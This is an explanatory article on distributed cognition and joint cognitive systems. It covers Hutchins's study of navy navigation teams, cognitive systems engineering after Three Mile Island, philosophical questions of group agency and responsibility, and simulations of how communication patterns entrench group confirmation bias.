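# Distributed cognition and joint cognitive systems: when people and machines think and act as one system

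## What it means to call a crew and its instruments one system

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies thinking as a process spread across people, instruments and time. It grew out of field studies in the 1980s and 1990s, especially on the bridges of navy ships and in airliner cockpits. In the same period, a group of psychologists and engineers who worked on nuclear control rooms developed a similar idea, the joint cognitive system, in which people and machines work as one unit to keep a process under control. Philosophers later asked whether such a unit thinks, acts, or can be held responsible for what it does.

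The standard example is fixing a ship's position at sea. When the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied US Navy crews in the 1980s, it took about five people to mark the ship's position on the chart, which they had to do every few minutes in restricted waters near land. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* describes a simplified version of the procedure. Two sailors each sight a landmark through an alidade, a telescopic device that shows the landmark's direction, or bearing. They report the bearings by telephone to a third sailor, who writes them in a log. The plotter, standing beside the log-keeper, draws the two lines of sight on the chart, and the ship should be where the lines cross.

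In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) credits the navigation team as a whole with working out the ship's position, and describes the team as a cognitive and computational system. The plotter drew the lines, but used directions measured by sailors at the alidades, who had no need to know where the ship was. The position also depended on the chart, for which surveyors had measured the coast years before and drawn it to scale. Each step is trivial for the person who performs it, and the steps in the right order make up the computation. Whether it sounds natural or absurd to credit the whole team depends largely on what one means by cognition.

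### Cognition as information processing

When Hutchins began his fieldwork, most cognitive scientists understood thinking as a kind of computation. The best-known statement of this idea came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, who in 1976 described a "physical symbol system". Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures. It also has processes that create, copy, change and destroy these structures. A symbol stands for an object if the system can use the symbol to affect the object or to let its own behaviour depend on that object. Newell and Simon proposed that anything capable of general intelligent action is a physical symbol system, and that any such system could show general intelligence if it was large enough and suitably organised.

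Mental arithmetic fits the description well. A shopper who adds 48 and 27 starts with representations of two numbers and ends with a representation of a third. The same shopper can do the sum with a pencil, and a cash register can do it with gears or circuits. David Marr, who studied vision, explained why the account could leave out the material. He distinguished what a system computes and why from which representations and procedures it uses, and both from what physically carries them out. The three ways of adding differ in procedure and material but compute the same sum.

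This conception does not require cognition to happen inside a person's head. Newell and Simon could hardly have required that, since they wanted their definition to cover digital computers as well as people. The restriction to individuals came from research practice. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) describe the traditional view as one that looks for cognitive events in the manipulation of symbols inside individual actors. They look instead at how the elements of a process work together to get something done, wherever it happens: "A process is not cognitive simply because it happens in a brain", and one that runs between several brains can still be cognitive.

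Hutchins describes the work on a ship's bridge in terms of representational states. A representational state is the condition of a medium that carries information, such as the setting of an alidade, a number spoken over the telephone, a pencil line, or whatever a sailor holds in memory between hearing a bearing and writing it down. Hutchins describes computation as the "propagation of representational state across a variety of media". This lets him use the same terms for what happens inside people's heads and between them, without committing himself to the kind of computation that goes on inside any particular sailor. Blomberg highlights a bolder claim by Hutchins, that symbol manipulation was a metaphor when psychologists applied it to the mind but is a literal description of what people do with logs and charts.

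Hutchins also calls the combination of person and tool that performs a task at a given moment a functional system. The term comes from the work of Alexander Luria, a Soviet neuropsychologist who treated patients with brain injuries. In Luria's sense, a functional system has a constant task and reaches a constant result by variable means. His simplest example was breathing. The task is always to get air to the lungs, and if the diaphragm fails, the muscles between the ribs can take over. Luria thought that memory and writing work in a similar way, through several brain regions whose contributions can change, and he counted outside aids, such as a knot in a handkerchief, among the means. The parts of the functional system also change as Hutchins's bearing taker works. They include the degree scale and the hairline in the sight while he lines up the alidade, and the system has other parts when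 he turns to the telephone.

### Two research traditions

In November 1980 Hutchins was aboard a navy ship, bound for Seattle, to study the men who ran its steam plant. He went up to the bridge for the last hours of the trip, partly for the fresh air, and logged 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes, but the navigation team interested him more. In 1984, as a civilian scientist at a Navy research centre in San Diego, he went back to sea to study how individuals think in their ordinary surroundings. He realised only after his first period aboard how much of the thinking the crew shared. Researchers in his field, cognitive anthropology, had asked what a person must know to live in a culture, and had looked for the answer inside the person. Hutchins changed the unit of analysis, the thing whose behaviour a study sets out to explain, from the single navigator to the team with its tools. He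 worked from audio recordings of talk on the bridge. For his later research on airliners he watched pilots in flight, interviewed them, read the operating manuals and took part in the training programmes for two modern aircraft. In a later paper Hutchins restated the central charge of his book, that cognitive scientists had mistaken the abilities of a person working with other people and things for the abilities of whatever is inside the person. He conceded that the book had given "a profoundly incomplete answer" to the question of how the interaction produces such abilities.

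The engineering tradition owes much to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when a nuclear reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted while the operators misunderstood the state of the plant. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, in *Anomaly Response*, call the accident a "fundamental surprise", which a National Academies panel on nuclear safety defines as the sudden recognition that one's beliefs are incompatible with reality. Within a year, observers were watching operators handle simulated faults in a full-scale training simulator. Woods and Hollnagel recall that one operator would go over to the reactor displays and the observers could not tell how he knew to look there; when they asked, the operators gave only vague answers. Hollnagel and Woods began working together in 1979, according to *Cognitive systems*, Bade's (2008) review of their books. In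 the early 1980s they founded a field they called cognitive systems engineering. Their 1983 paper, reprinted as *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999), opposes the habit of taking a human-machine system apart as if it were a mechanism. According to a passage from the reprint that Flach (2017) quotes in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, people are obviously cognitive systems, machines are potentially cognitive systems, and the human-machine system "regarded as a whole is definitely a cognitive system".

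Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, lists the problems that Hollnagel and Woods had in view. Computers were making workplaces more complex, organisations were introducing the new technology badly, and the available models represented people as fairly simple information processors. The last complaint partly separates their approach from that of Hutchins, who kept the computational idea of cognition and applied it to a larger unit. Hollnagel had been criticising the information-processing approach in psychology since the 1970s, and he and Woods objected that it treats people as responding to the information in front of them, when people also search for information and select it. Their early definition of a cognitive system still mentions symbol manipulation, but their later work defines it by control, as a system that can adjust what it does in the light of experience and so stay on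 course. "Cognitive" therefore has a somewhat different meaning when Hutchins applies it to a navigation team than when Hollnagel and Woods apply it to a control-room crew.

In practice, researchers have moved easily between the two lines of work. In *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, a keynote address to the Cognitive Science Society, Woods (1994) borrowed the phrase "in the wild" from Hutchins and credited both with one unifying idea, that the operators, their organisation, the automation, the alarms, the written procedures and the paper notes can be viewed as "a single cognitive system".

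### Four claims that need four arguments

Any working arrangement of people and machines is a hybrid system. To say so is only to say that the parts work together, and nobody disputes that a ship's bridge has one. Stronger statements need support, and the difference becomes serious after a disaster. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people aboard. "The ship shot down the airliner" may mean only that the missiles came from its launchers. It may also mean that the crew and their machines, as one unit, misjudged the situation, took a decision and bear the blame. Writers on the subject often run together four claims of increasing strength:

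- The system processes information. It takes in representations, transforms them and passes them on.
- The system thinks. The processing amounts to cognition, and the cognition belongs to the whole.
- The system acts. The whole pursues goals, and what results is its own doing.
- The system is responsible. Praise or blame for what happens properly falls on the whole.

Blomberg did much to separate such claims. He distinguishes the claim that a socio-technical system (people in an organisation, with their tools) computes from the claim that it has a form of agency, and both from the claim that one person's thinking can extend into the objects around them. His analysis covers agency but not responsibility, which raises further questions that belong to moral philosophy.

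Some philosophers grant that a navigation team processes information but deny that it thinks. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, as Blomberg reports, regard Hutchins's theory as one of "naturally occurring computation", and hold that cognition proper occurs, as a matter of fact, only in brains. Robert Rupert allows that such teams compute in a sense, but thinks that calling them cognitive systems explains nothing more. Researchers can accept either position and still study the whole bridge, because the unit of analysis may be wider than the thing that thinks. In a London Underground control room that the sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff observed, two members of staff constantly monitored each other's work and shaped their own actions so that the other could follow them. A researcher has to watch both people to understand either one, and can do so without supposing that the room has thoughts.

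The philosopher Ronald Giere takes a middle position. He calls the team and its tools a cognitive system because they keep producing knowledge of the ship's position, and he treats "cognition" as a technical term that specialists may define as they need. But he refuses to say that the system believes or remembers anything. In his view, the knowledge is in the heads of the plotter and perhaps one or two others.

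Saying that a system acts goes further than saying that it thinks. If someone does long division on paper, and the paper really is part of the thinking, the person is still the one who does the division, and there is no need for a second agent made up of person and paper. A navigation team is harder to describe this way because no single member is central to it. Hutchins attributes perception, memory and error detection to the team as a whole, and he and James Hollan have written that institutions may have goals that no individual has. Blomberg thinks this commits them to some form of group agency. He also thinks the argument has to start from agency, because it is plausible to call the team's computations its thinking only if the team is some kind of agent. On that view, the claims about thought and action are much more closely connected than the list suggests, though each still has to be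 shown.

An agent is also not automatically responsible for what it does. A dog that steals a sausage acts on what it smells and wants, and a two-year-old may push a cup off a table on purpose. Most people would call both of them agents but would not blame either the way they blame an adult. Anyone who holds a crew and its machines responsible as one unit must therefore show more than that the unit acts.

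Much useful work doesn't depend on the stronger claims. Someone redesigning a control room can trace how information moves through it and where it gets lost, and Blomberg sees no problem with using distributed cognition for that purpose.

### Agents, responsibility and accountability

An agent is something that does things, rather than something that things merely happen to. Philosophers usually mean an intentional agent, which represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. A helmsman who sees a buoy ahead, wants to miss it and turns the wheel meets this description. The rudder also moves, but it has no representation of the buoy and no goal. Engineers use the word more freely. Woods uses "agent-like machines" to mean automation that can carry out long sequences of tasks without further instructions, and Baxter describes the "co-agency" of human and machine to insist that designers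 consider the two together. An autopilot can be an agent in the engineers' sense even if it is an open question whether it is one in the philosophers' sense.

Responsibility has a causal meaning and a moral one. A storm that wrecks a ship is responsible for the wreck only in the causal sense. An agent is morally responsible for what it did or failed to do if it deserves praise or blame for it. That normally requires that the agent could understand what it was doing and could have acted differently for good reasons.

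Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one owes the other an explanation, and the other may ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A person can be held accountable without being to blame. A navy may relieve a captain of command because the ship ran aground while he slept, even if he had given sensible orders and chosen a competent officer of the watch. Someone can also be to blame without being held accountable, as when a sailor carelessly misreads a bearing and nobody ever asks him about it.

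## How a navigation team works out where its ship is

A navy crew draws three lines of sight to fix a ship's position. Two are enough, but the third helps the crew catch mistakes, which are common on a ship's bridge.

The ship that Hutchins calls the USS Palau was an amphibious helicopter carrier based in San Diego. He changed the names of the ship and everyone aboard. In open water one person can do all the navigation. Near land the Palau used a team of up to ten, according to *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book. About half worked directly on fixing the ship's position, which the team usually did every three minutes. The others measured the depth of the water, watched the radar, steered or supervised.

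### Following one bearing to the chart

Suppose the ship is heading due north at 10 knots and the crew can see three landmarks, each 2,000 yards away. Navigators give bearings as three digits, in degrees clockwise from north. A radio mast bears 030, a lighthouse due east of the ship bears 090, and a water tower bears 330.

The plotter chooses landmarks from their printed symbols on the chart. He looks for ones in widely different directions, because lines that cross at a narrow angle leave the ship's position uncertain. The name of one landmark, a lighthouse, then goes over the telephone circuit to the bearing taker on the starboard wing, the open platform on the right-hand side of the bridge. The printed symbol has now become a spoken name, which the bearing taker has to remember and match with an object on the shore.

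At a signal over the circuit, the bearing taker turns his alidade until the hairline covers the lighthouse. The angle of the alidade now represents the direction of the lighthouse. Under the hairline he sees a scale of degrees, which the ship's gyrocompass keeps lined up with true north, and he converts the angle to a number by reading off 090.

He may have to remember the number until the telephone line is free, and then he speaks it into the telephone. A spoken bearing is gone in a second, but the recorder, who keeps the bearing log, writes down 090 and repeats it aloud. The team now has a lasting record of the number, and the plotter beside the recorder has heard it.

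The plotter turns the number back into an angle by setting it on a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm. He lays the hoey on the chart, lines it up with north, brings the arm against the lighthouse symbol and draws a pencil line. The lighthouse bears 090 from every point on that line, so the ship must be somewhere along it. The crew has to convert the angle to a number because they can't send the angle itself over a telephone. The other two bearings reach the plotter the same way, one of them from the port wing.

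The three lines would meet at a point if every reading were perfect, but small errors make them form a small triangle, and the plotter takes the ship to be inside it. In the example, an error of half a degree in the lighthouse bearing shifts its line by about 17 yards at the ship (2,000 × tan 0.5°), and the triangle has sides of roughly 20 yards. If the bearing taker reads 095 instead of 090, the line shifts by 175 yards (2,000 × tan 5°) and the sides grow to about 200 yards. The plotter can see at once that something is wrong, even if he doesn't know the correct bearing.

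The size of the triangle does not show which of the three lines is wrong. And if the ship and all three landmarks lie on one circle, the three lines will still meet at a single point when the compass is off by a constant amount, but that point will not be the ship's position. The plotter's choice of landmarks therefore affects both how precise the next fix is and how well it can be checked.

Lastly, the plotter projects the ship's track forward from the fix and marks where the ship should be three minutes later. He uses this predicted position to choose the next landmarks. At 10 knots, the ship in the example should be 1,000 yards further north by then, and the lighthouse should bear about 117, so a report of 107 would look doubtful even before anyone drew a line.

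Senior members of the team may know every job, but Keller and Bazerman note that no one person is aware of everything going on at any given moment. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 4*, a course guide to the book, raises the question of how a stable sequence of actions can come about when no member has the whole sequence in mind. In the fix, this happens largely because each person's output is the next person's cue. The recorder needs a rule like "when you hear a bearing, write it down and say it again", the plotter needs one that starts when he hears the recorder, and the clock sets off the next round.

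### Reading off the speed

To project the next position, the plotter needs the ship's speed. If the last two fixes are 1,000 yards and three minutes apart, he could convert the yards into half a nautical mile and the minutes into a twentieth of an hour, then divide the distance by the time to get 10 knots (a knot is one nautical mile per hour). In practice he uses the three-minute rule and drops two zeros from the distance in yards.

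The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and navigators count a nautical mile as 2,000 yards, the figure in the training text *Time, Speed, and Distance Basics*. A ship that covers *d* yards in three minutes covers 20*d* yards in an hour, so its speed in knots is 20*d*/2,000, or *d*/100. A nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, so the answer is slightly more than one per cent too high, which hardly matters over three minutes.

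The plotter can now find the speed with almost no arithmetic. He sets the points of a pair of dividers on the last two fixes, moves the dividers to the yard scale on the chart and reads 1,000, which means 10 knots. To find the next position, he reverses the process. He converts 10 knots to 1,000 yards, opens the dividers to that distance on the scale and steps it off along the course. ADF Careers' *Maritime Warfare Officers, Pilots & Aviation Warfare Officers*, preparation material for applicants to the Australian forces, extends the relation to six-minute and one-minute intervals. It adds that most navigators prefer certain speeds when they steer by landmarks, because those speeds make the sums easier.

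Hutchins argued in a 1990 chapter on the navigation team that such tools "transform the task the person has to do" rather than amplify the person's abilities, as quoted in AcaWiki's summary of the chapter, *The technology of team navigation*. A plotter who uses the rule is no faster at division, because he no longer divides. The people who settled on yards and three-minute intervals did the division for him in advance, much as the surveyors had measured the coast for him. A psychologist who tested the plotter alone in a quiet room would learn little about how well he can find a ship's speed on the bridge.

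The intermediate steps also depend on the tools. Hutchins compared navigation on the Palau with that of traditional Micronesian navigators, who cross long stretches of the Pacific without charts or instruments. They track their progress by picturing how an island off to one side, often below the horizon, moves against the points where known stars rise and set. Hutchins holds that both methods fit the same description at the level of what has to be computed. But the Micronesian navigator has no bearing log in which to misread a number, and no triangle that would show an error. The strengths and weaknesses of the fix cycle come from its particular set of tools and jobs.

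### Catching mistakes inside the team

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) studied navigation teams on several navy ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. The teams caught and corrected virtually all of the mistakes themselves, so the finished positions showed little sign of them. They attribute the errors to the team's second task, which is to keep itself going as experienced sailors leave and beginners replace them. Schools can teach some of the skills, but people mostly learn to work together by doing it, and they make mistakes while they learn.

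To catch a mistake, someone must be able to see or hear it, know enough to recognise it, and be paying attention. On a navy bridge, the people who can see or hear a mistake also tend to know enough to recognise it, because of how sailors are promoted. Sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to recording and plotting them, which is the same order in which the information travels. The plotter who receives a bad bearing has usually taken bearings himself and knows how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned this.

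Differences in how team members think about a bearing also help them catch errors. A bearing taker may treat 090 as just three digits on a scale, so he can report an absurd bearing without noticing. The plotter has to treat the same digits as a direction across the chart. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing bearing takers a full compass circle instead of the short stretch of scale visible in the sight, so that they too would think in directions. But they note that a sailor who knows roughly what the bearing should be may start to see what he expects, which would make his reading a less independent check on everyone else's.

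One incident in the study shows how working in view of others helps a team catch mistakes. At noon, with the ship directly west of a harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how far west the ship should go to be back at the harbour by 1600. He measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of these lengths from the entrance. If the ship was then one hour from the harbour, it would have taken three more hours to reach his mark and another four to return, arriving at 1900. Of the four hours available, one would be needed to return from the ship's present position, so the ship could spend half of the remaining three going west. A more experienced quartermaster saw the mark and objected straight away. If the novice had done the sum in his head, his colleague could not have corrected him until he announced the answer, and would then have had to guess where he went wrong.

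Hutchins uses the term "horizon of observation" for the part of the work that each person can see or hear. A wider horizon gives people more chances to correct each other but also more distractions. Overlapping knowledge means paying to train several people for the same job. Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the computation without taking part in it. He catches mistakes that the others miss, but the team has one fewer qualified person doing the work, and he may notice an error only after several others have relied on it. People don't always learn from being corrected. A busy plotter may only have time to complain, and the bearing taker then has to work out what he did wrong.

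Under a heavy workload, tired and hurried sailors make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for checking each other's work. Two sailors with the same training are therefore less reliable than two independent safeguards, because both can be overloaded at the same time.

### When the gyrocompass failed

Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* opens with the Palau returning to San Diego after several days at sea. The ship was making about 10 knots in the narrow channel at the harbour entrance when it lost steam, and with it electrical power and normal steering. A large ship at that speed can't stop quickly, so the crew still needed to know where it was. About 25 minutes later they anchored safely just outside the channel.

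The gyrocompass was one of the casualties. Its loss changed the navigation team's task, because the scale in the alidade no longer showed true directions. A bearing taker could now report only the relative bearing, the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. To turn it into a bearing that the plotter could draw, the team had to add three more numbers:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

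The heading came from a magnetic compass, which has to be corrected for deviation and variation. Deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's own steel. It changes as the ship turns, and the crew looks it up in a table. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north, which the chart gives for the area. The navigator adds both to the compass reading to get the true heading, counting easterly values as positive and westerly ones as negative, and subtracts 360 if the total is above 360.

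In a made-up but realistic example, the lighthouse has a relative bearing of 110°, the magnetic compass reads 324°, the deviation is 2° east and the variation is 14° east. These add up to 450°, and subtracting 360° gives a true bearing of 090°. This would be easy at a desk, but it was harder on the Palau, where the numbers came from different places at different moments and the team needed three such totals for each fix while the ship kept moving.

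The order of the additions also matters. Working out three bearings separately takes nine additions. But if the crew takes the sightings together, heading, deviation and variation are the same for all three. Adding these first gives the ship's true heading, 340 in the example, in two additions. Each landmark then needs only one more, for a total of five. This order also makes the work easier to share, since one person can prepare the true heading while another waits for the bearings. Adding the numbers as they arrive may also give the right answer, but it takes more work and leaves more numbers to hold in memory.

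In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) found from the recordings that the team searched rather chaotically, trying different ways of doing and dividing the calculations before it settled into a stable pattern. People usually explain a change in how a group works by saying that a designer planned it, or that the members thought it over and agreed on something better. Some of the team's changes did look deliberate, but the division of the mental work came from individuals adjusting to what seemed to be the demands of their own part of the job. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8* also concludes that no representation of the team's overall activity guided the changes.

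A simple case shows how that can happen. One man has the heading in front of him, so he adds it before passing a number on. His partner notices that this step is done and adds only what is missing. In the next round, each expects the other to do the same again. The arrangement lasts if it saves effort, and if the two get in each other's way, one of them changes something. Neither has to picture the whole arrangement, but both must understand the sum. This overlapping knowledge, which normally helps a team catch errors, also lets its members take over parts of each other's work.

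Hutchins concludes that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself before it was discovered by any of the participants". The evidence clearly shows that a workable division of labour was in place before anyone could have described it, but saying that the organization discovered it is a stronger claim. Walkers who take the shortest way across a field wear down a path that none of them planned, and few people would say that the walkers as a group discovered it. The case for discovery is stronger for the crew, who shared a task and corrected one another. Still, one can accept everything Hutchins observed without deciding whether the team had a mind of its own.

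### How far the evidence goes

The claim about reliability has the broader support. Seifert and Hutchins watched teams at work on real voyages, recorded audio on three ships and video on one of them, and saw teams produce reliable positions even though their members made many errors. Hutchins also had years of experience in ocean navigation, so he could recognise mistakes that an ordinary observer would have missed. But they give no count of errors, and they knew of no way to measure the trade-offs they described. We can't tell from the paper, for instance, how many mistakes an evaluator would have to catch to make up for the work he no longer does.

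In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on the gCaptain forum, a seafarer offers a modest outside check on Hutchins's 1990 chapter, writing that it matches what he saw on US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. He says it leaves out a second team, in the ship's combat information centre, that plotted the position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and as a backup in case visibility dropped. Another contributor points out that the book does mention this team. Part of the ship's safety comes from the radar team, a separate group with its own instruments, which would not share a misreading made on the bridge wing. An analysis of the bridge alone would miss this, and safety would seem to depend on what the bridge team's members know about each other's jobs.

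The account of reorganisation rests on much less evidence: one team on one ship, during one emergency that ended well. Hutchins shows in detail that a group can find a workable division of labour without designing it, but he can't show from one case how often groups manage this, or whether a crew with less shared training would have kept adding the wrong numbers. The case also doesn't show that unplanned solutions are better than planned ones, since an officer who had practised the sum beforehand might have assigned the work sensibly in the first minute. Hutchins himself used computer simulations to study some general questions about communication in groups.

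His audio recordings also preserve what people said but not where they pointed or looked. With a later grant, he digitised his old video recordings and analysed them again. *Robust Embodied Navigation* describes his hypothesis that the team coped with disturbances partly because of how navigators use their bodies in the work. If he is right, an account that tracks only the numbers passed between people and tools omits some of what made the team robust.

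In the fieldwork, the bearing taker still has to recognise a lighthouse, read a scale and choose the right moment to speak. This fits Bazerman's reading of the book, that the mental work inside each person is much narrower than the whole task would suggest, better than it fits Bruno Latour's. Latour, a sociologist of science who also reviewed the book, took its central point to be that cognition "has nothing to do with minds nor with individuals", which goes further than the fieldwork does.

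It is also uncertain how well the method works elsewhere. Blomberg cites two researchers in human-computer interaction, Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who think it suits highly structured systems with an overall goal. Ship navigation is an extreme case because everyone on the bridge wants to keep the ship from running aground, procedures fix most of the steps, and the crew can check its answers against the coast. A hospital ward or a ministry has less agreement about goals, fewer fixed procedures and fewer clear ways to check answers, so an observer there would have more trouble saying what the system is computing or when it has made a mistake.

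Ships do not always have the redundancy that Hutchins saw. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, after its satellite receiver had lost its signal and had been estimating the ship's position for more than a day. The officers plotted the receiver's positions without properly checking them against an independent source. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge*, a study of the accident, argues that automation creates new ways to make errors and delays the chances to notice them. A wrong bearing on the Palau usually produced a large triangle within minutes, but the position on the Royal Majesty's display looked normal while the ship drifted miles off course.

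## How patterns of communication change what a group concludes

Passing on more information can do harm, as with the bearing taker who starts to see the number he expects. Hutchins explored this problem with computer simulations of groups, first in a 1991 chapter, "The Social Organization of Distributed Cognition", and then in *Cognition in the Wild*. He was arguing against the common assumption, described in UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5*, that more communication always makes a social system more effective.

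### Interpretations as networks of hypotheses

The simulated groups face a problem like that of a crew that sees a light ahead at night. The crew needs an interpretation made up of several hypotheses, such as that the light is on a ship, that the ship is coming closer, and that it will pass to the left. Hutchins calls the relations between hypotheses constraints in a passage of the book that a blog reposted as *Interpretation formation as Constraint Satisfaction* (2020). Some hypotheses support one another and others exclude one another. Evidence bears directly on only a few hypotheses, and the rest become more or less likely through their links to those few. A good interpretation is internally consistent and fits the available data.

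Each member of a simulated group is a small network with one node for each hypothesis. Each node has an activation, a number that represents how strongly the member accepts that hypothesis. Positive links join hypotheses that support each other, and negative links join those that conflict. The activations change round by round until they settle into a stable pattern, which is the member's interpretation.

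Smart, Sycara and Richardson, in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition*, give an update rule for a later model of the same kind, which they adapted from work by the psychologists Thomas Shultz and Mark Lepper. It starts with the net input to node *i*:

net*ᵢ* = resist*ᵢ* × (Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼaⱼ* + comm*ᵢ*)

Here *aⱼ* is the activation of a connected node, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the link, and comm*ᵢ* is what other members communicate about the same hypothesis. The factor resist*ᵢ* sets how easily the node changes; despite its name, a low value means strong resistance. The new activation is then:

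*aᵢ*(t+1) = *aᵢ*(t) + net*ᵢ* × (ceiling − *aᵢ*(t)), if net*ᵢ* is positive

*aᵢ*(t+1) = *aᵢ*(t) + net*ᵢ* × (*aᵢ*(t) − floor), if net*ᵢ* is negative

Positive input moves a node part of the way to its maximum, and negative input moves it part of the way to its minimum.

Hutchins gave the members different starting beliefs, access to evidence, and links between hypotheses, so that two members could draw different conclusions from the same facts. He also varied who communicated with whom, how strongly one member's activation affected another's (which he called persuasiveness), and when communication began.

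### What early talk does

Even a member that receives no messages shows confirmation bias. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, describe this as a tendency to seek out, engage with and trust information that confirms one's beliefs, and to resist information that contradicts them. Only the resistance appears in Hutchins's networks, which cannot seek evidence. A strongly active hypothesis inhibits its rivals through negative links, so new evidence for a rival must first overcome that inhibition.

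Communication from the outset made the bias much worse, and the group's bias was usually more extreme than that of isolated members. According to Smart and colleagues' summary, the members were under pressure to find a shared interpretation and often gave too little weight to the evidence. When Hutchins restarted a group with greater persuasiveness, its members moved to the available interpretations faster and then responded little to further evidence. Sometimes different clusters of members settled on different interpretations, so strong communication can produce entrenched camps as well as false unanimity.

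Hutchins discusses the extreme case, a "megamind" imagined by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, in a passage reposted as *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020). Hutchins thought that such a mind would be more prone to confirmation bias than any individual. Asked whether real people could communicate richly enough for this to happen, he answered "Perhaps". He cites a 1982 experiment in which Robert Buckhout asked groups of witnesses to describe a crime suspect together. Their joint descriptions were more complete than the individual ones but also contained significantly more false details. This supports the idea that talk can add errors, though it does not show that the witnesses would have defended those errors against new evidence.

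### An invented example with three lookouts

Suppose three lookouts see a ship's light at night. The ship is approaching, but all three start with a hunch that it is going away, so in each lookout the hypothesis "going away" has an activation of 0.5 and "approaching" has 0. The light is slowly getting brighter, and this evidence adds a constant 0.6 to the sum in brackets for "approaching". The two hypotheses inhibit each other with a weight of −1, activations run from 0 to 1, and resist is 0.5. When the lookouts talk, each hypothesis in one lookout also receives half of the same hypothesis's activation in each of the other two. All the nodes change at the same time.

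For a lookout who works alone, the net input to "approaching" in the first round is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05, which raises its activation from 0 to 0.05. The hunch stays at 0.5 because "approaching" is inactive when the round begins. From the second round on, the activation of "approaching" grows and reduces that of the hunch.

If the lookouts talk from the start, "approaching" again rises to 0.05. But the hunch now receives 0.25 from each of the other two, so its net input is 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, and it rises to 0.625. By the third round, the hunch outweighs the evidence, and "approaching" begins to fall.

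| Activation of "approaching" / "going away" | Start | After 10 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk from the first round | 0.00 / 0.50 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 |
| Ten rounds alone, then talk | 0.00 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.05 |

The lookouts who talk early have no extra evidence that the ship is going away. Each one hears two colleagues repeat his own hunch, and the rule counts this as support. The rule has no term for where a belief came from, whereas a sensible person might discount the agreement because everyone was guessing. The group also becomes harder to correct. At the start, any evidence above 0.5 would have begun to raise belief in the right hypothesis, but after ten rounds of talk it would have to be nearly 1.

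The result depends on when the lookouts start talking and how strong the evidence is. If they work alone for four rounds instead of ten before talking, they still reach the right answer, but one round alone is not enough. With evidence of 0.8 instead of 0.6, even lookouts who talk from the start eventually reach the right answer. Early talk keeps the group wrong when the evidence could correct one person's hunch but not a hunch that three people have already confirmed to one another.

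### Identical members, different conclusions

In both rows of the table, the same lookouts see the same light and follow the same rule, but they reach opposite conclusions because they talk at different times. Someone who knew everything about each lookout, but not when they talked, could not predict what the group would conclude.

Who talks to whom can have the same effect. In a passage reposted as *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020), Hutchins considers groups in which one member has the authority to decide what everyone will treat as true. If that member hears nothing from the others, the group's decision is that member's alone, and the alternatives the others explored are wasted. This can happen without anyone intending it. Hutchins mentions a ship collision in which someone in the group reached the correct interpretation, but it never got to the person in authority.

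In another version, the others report to the authority but not to one another. The authority follows the weight of their views and may change its interpretation as they change theirs. This arrangement keeps the reports independent and still yields one decision. A crew needs that when time is short, as it was when the Vincennes's crew mistook an airliner for an attacker.

Hutchins concludes that groups can have cognitive properties that differ from those of their members and depend on how the group is organised. The simulations support this in a limited sense, since the calculation for the lookouts used only their starting beliefs, the evidence, and the links within and between them. The group's stubbornness is like the stability of an arch. An arch consists only of stones, but its stability depends on how they fit together, and no single stone has it. This dependence on organisation is a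 good reason to make the whole crew the unit of analysis, but it doesn't settle whether the crew as a whole believes that the ship is going away.

The simulated communication is also much simpler than talk on a ship's bridge. Activation passes directly from a hypothesis in one member to the same hypothesis in another, so members can't misunderstand each other. Hutchins argues in the first half of the chapter that real navigators negotiate the meaning of a message, with help from their surroundings. The simulations therefore show that early talk can entrench a mistake, but not how often it does so in real crews.

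### When fewer connections help

In 2007 the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman found a related effect in a different kind of model. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, use the one they currently think better, and learn from their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. If everyone is connected to everyone else, a run of bad luck with the better method can lead the whole group to drop it, and then nobody produces the results that would reveal the mistake. Groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours took longer to agree but were right more often. Zollman's scientists draw proper statistical conclusions from the results they see, so a group can agree too early even without confirmation bias.

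Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that sparse networks have an advantage in this model mainly when the problem is hard, for instance because the two methods are almost equally good. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews experiments that also suggest difficulty matters. Winter Mason and colleagues found that densely connected groups did best on problems with a single good solution that anyone could approach step by step, while less connected groups did better on problems with many tempting but inferior solutions, because they kept considering more alternatives. A finding even closer to Hutchins's result on timing is that a group whose connections gradually grow denser can outperform one with any fixed network, because its members first explore on their own and then pool what they have found.

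Dense networks can either weaken or strengthen a minority's influence, depending on the evidence. In a simulation by Smart and colleagues, full connection gave a minority the least influence when everyone's evidence was weak, but the most when only the minority had strong evidence. A crew that restricts communication to protect independent judgement may therefore also slow the spread of decisive evidence that only one member has seen.

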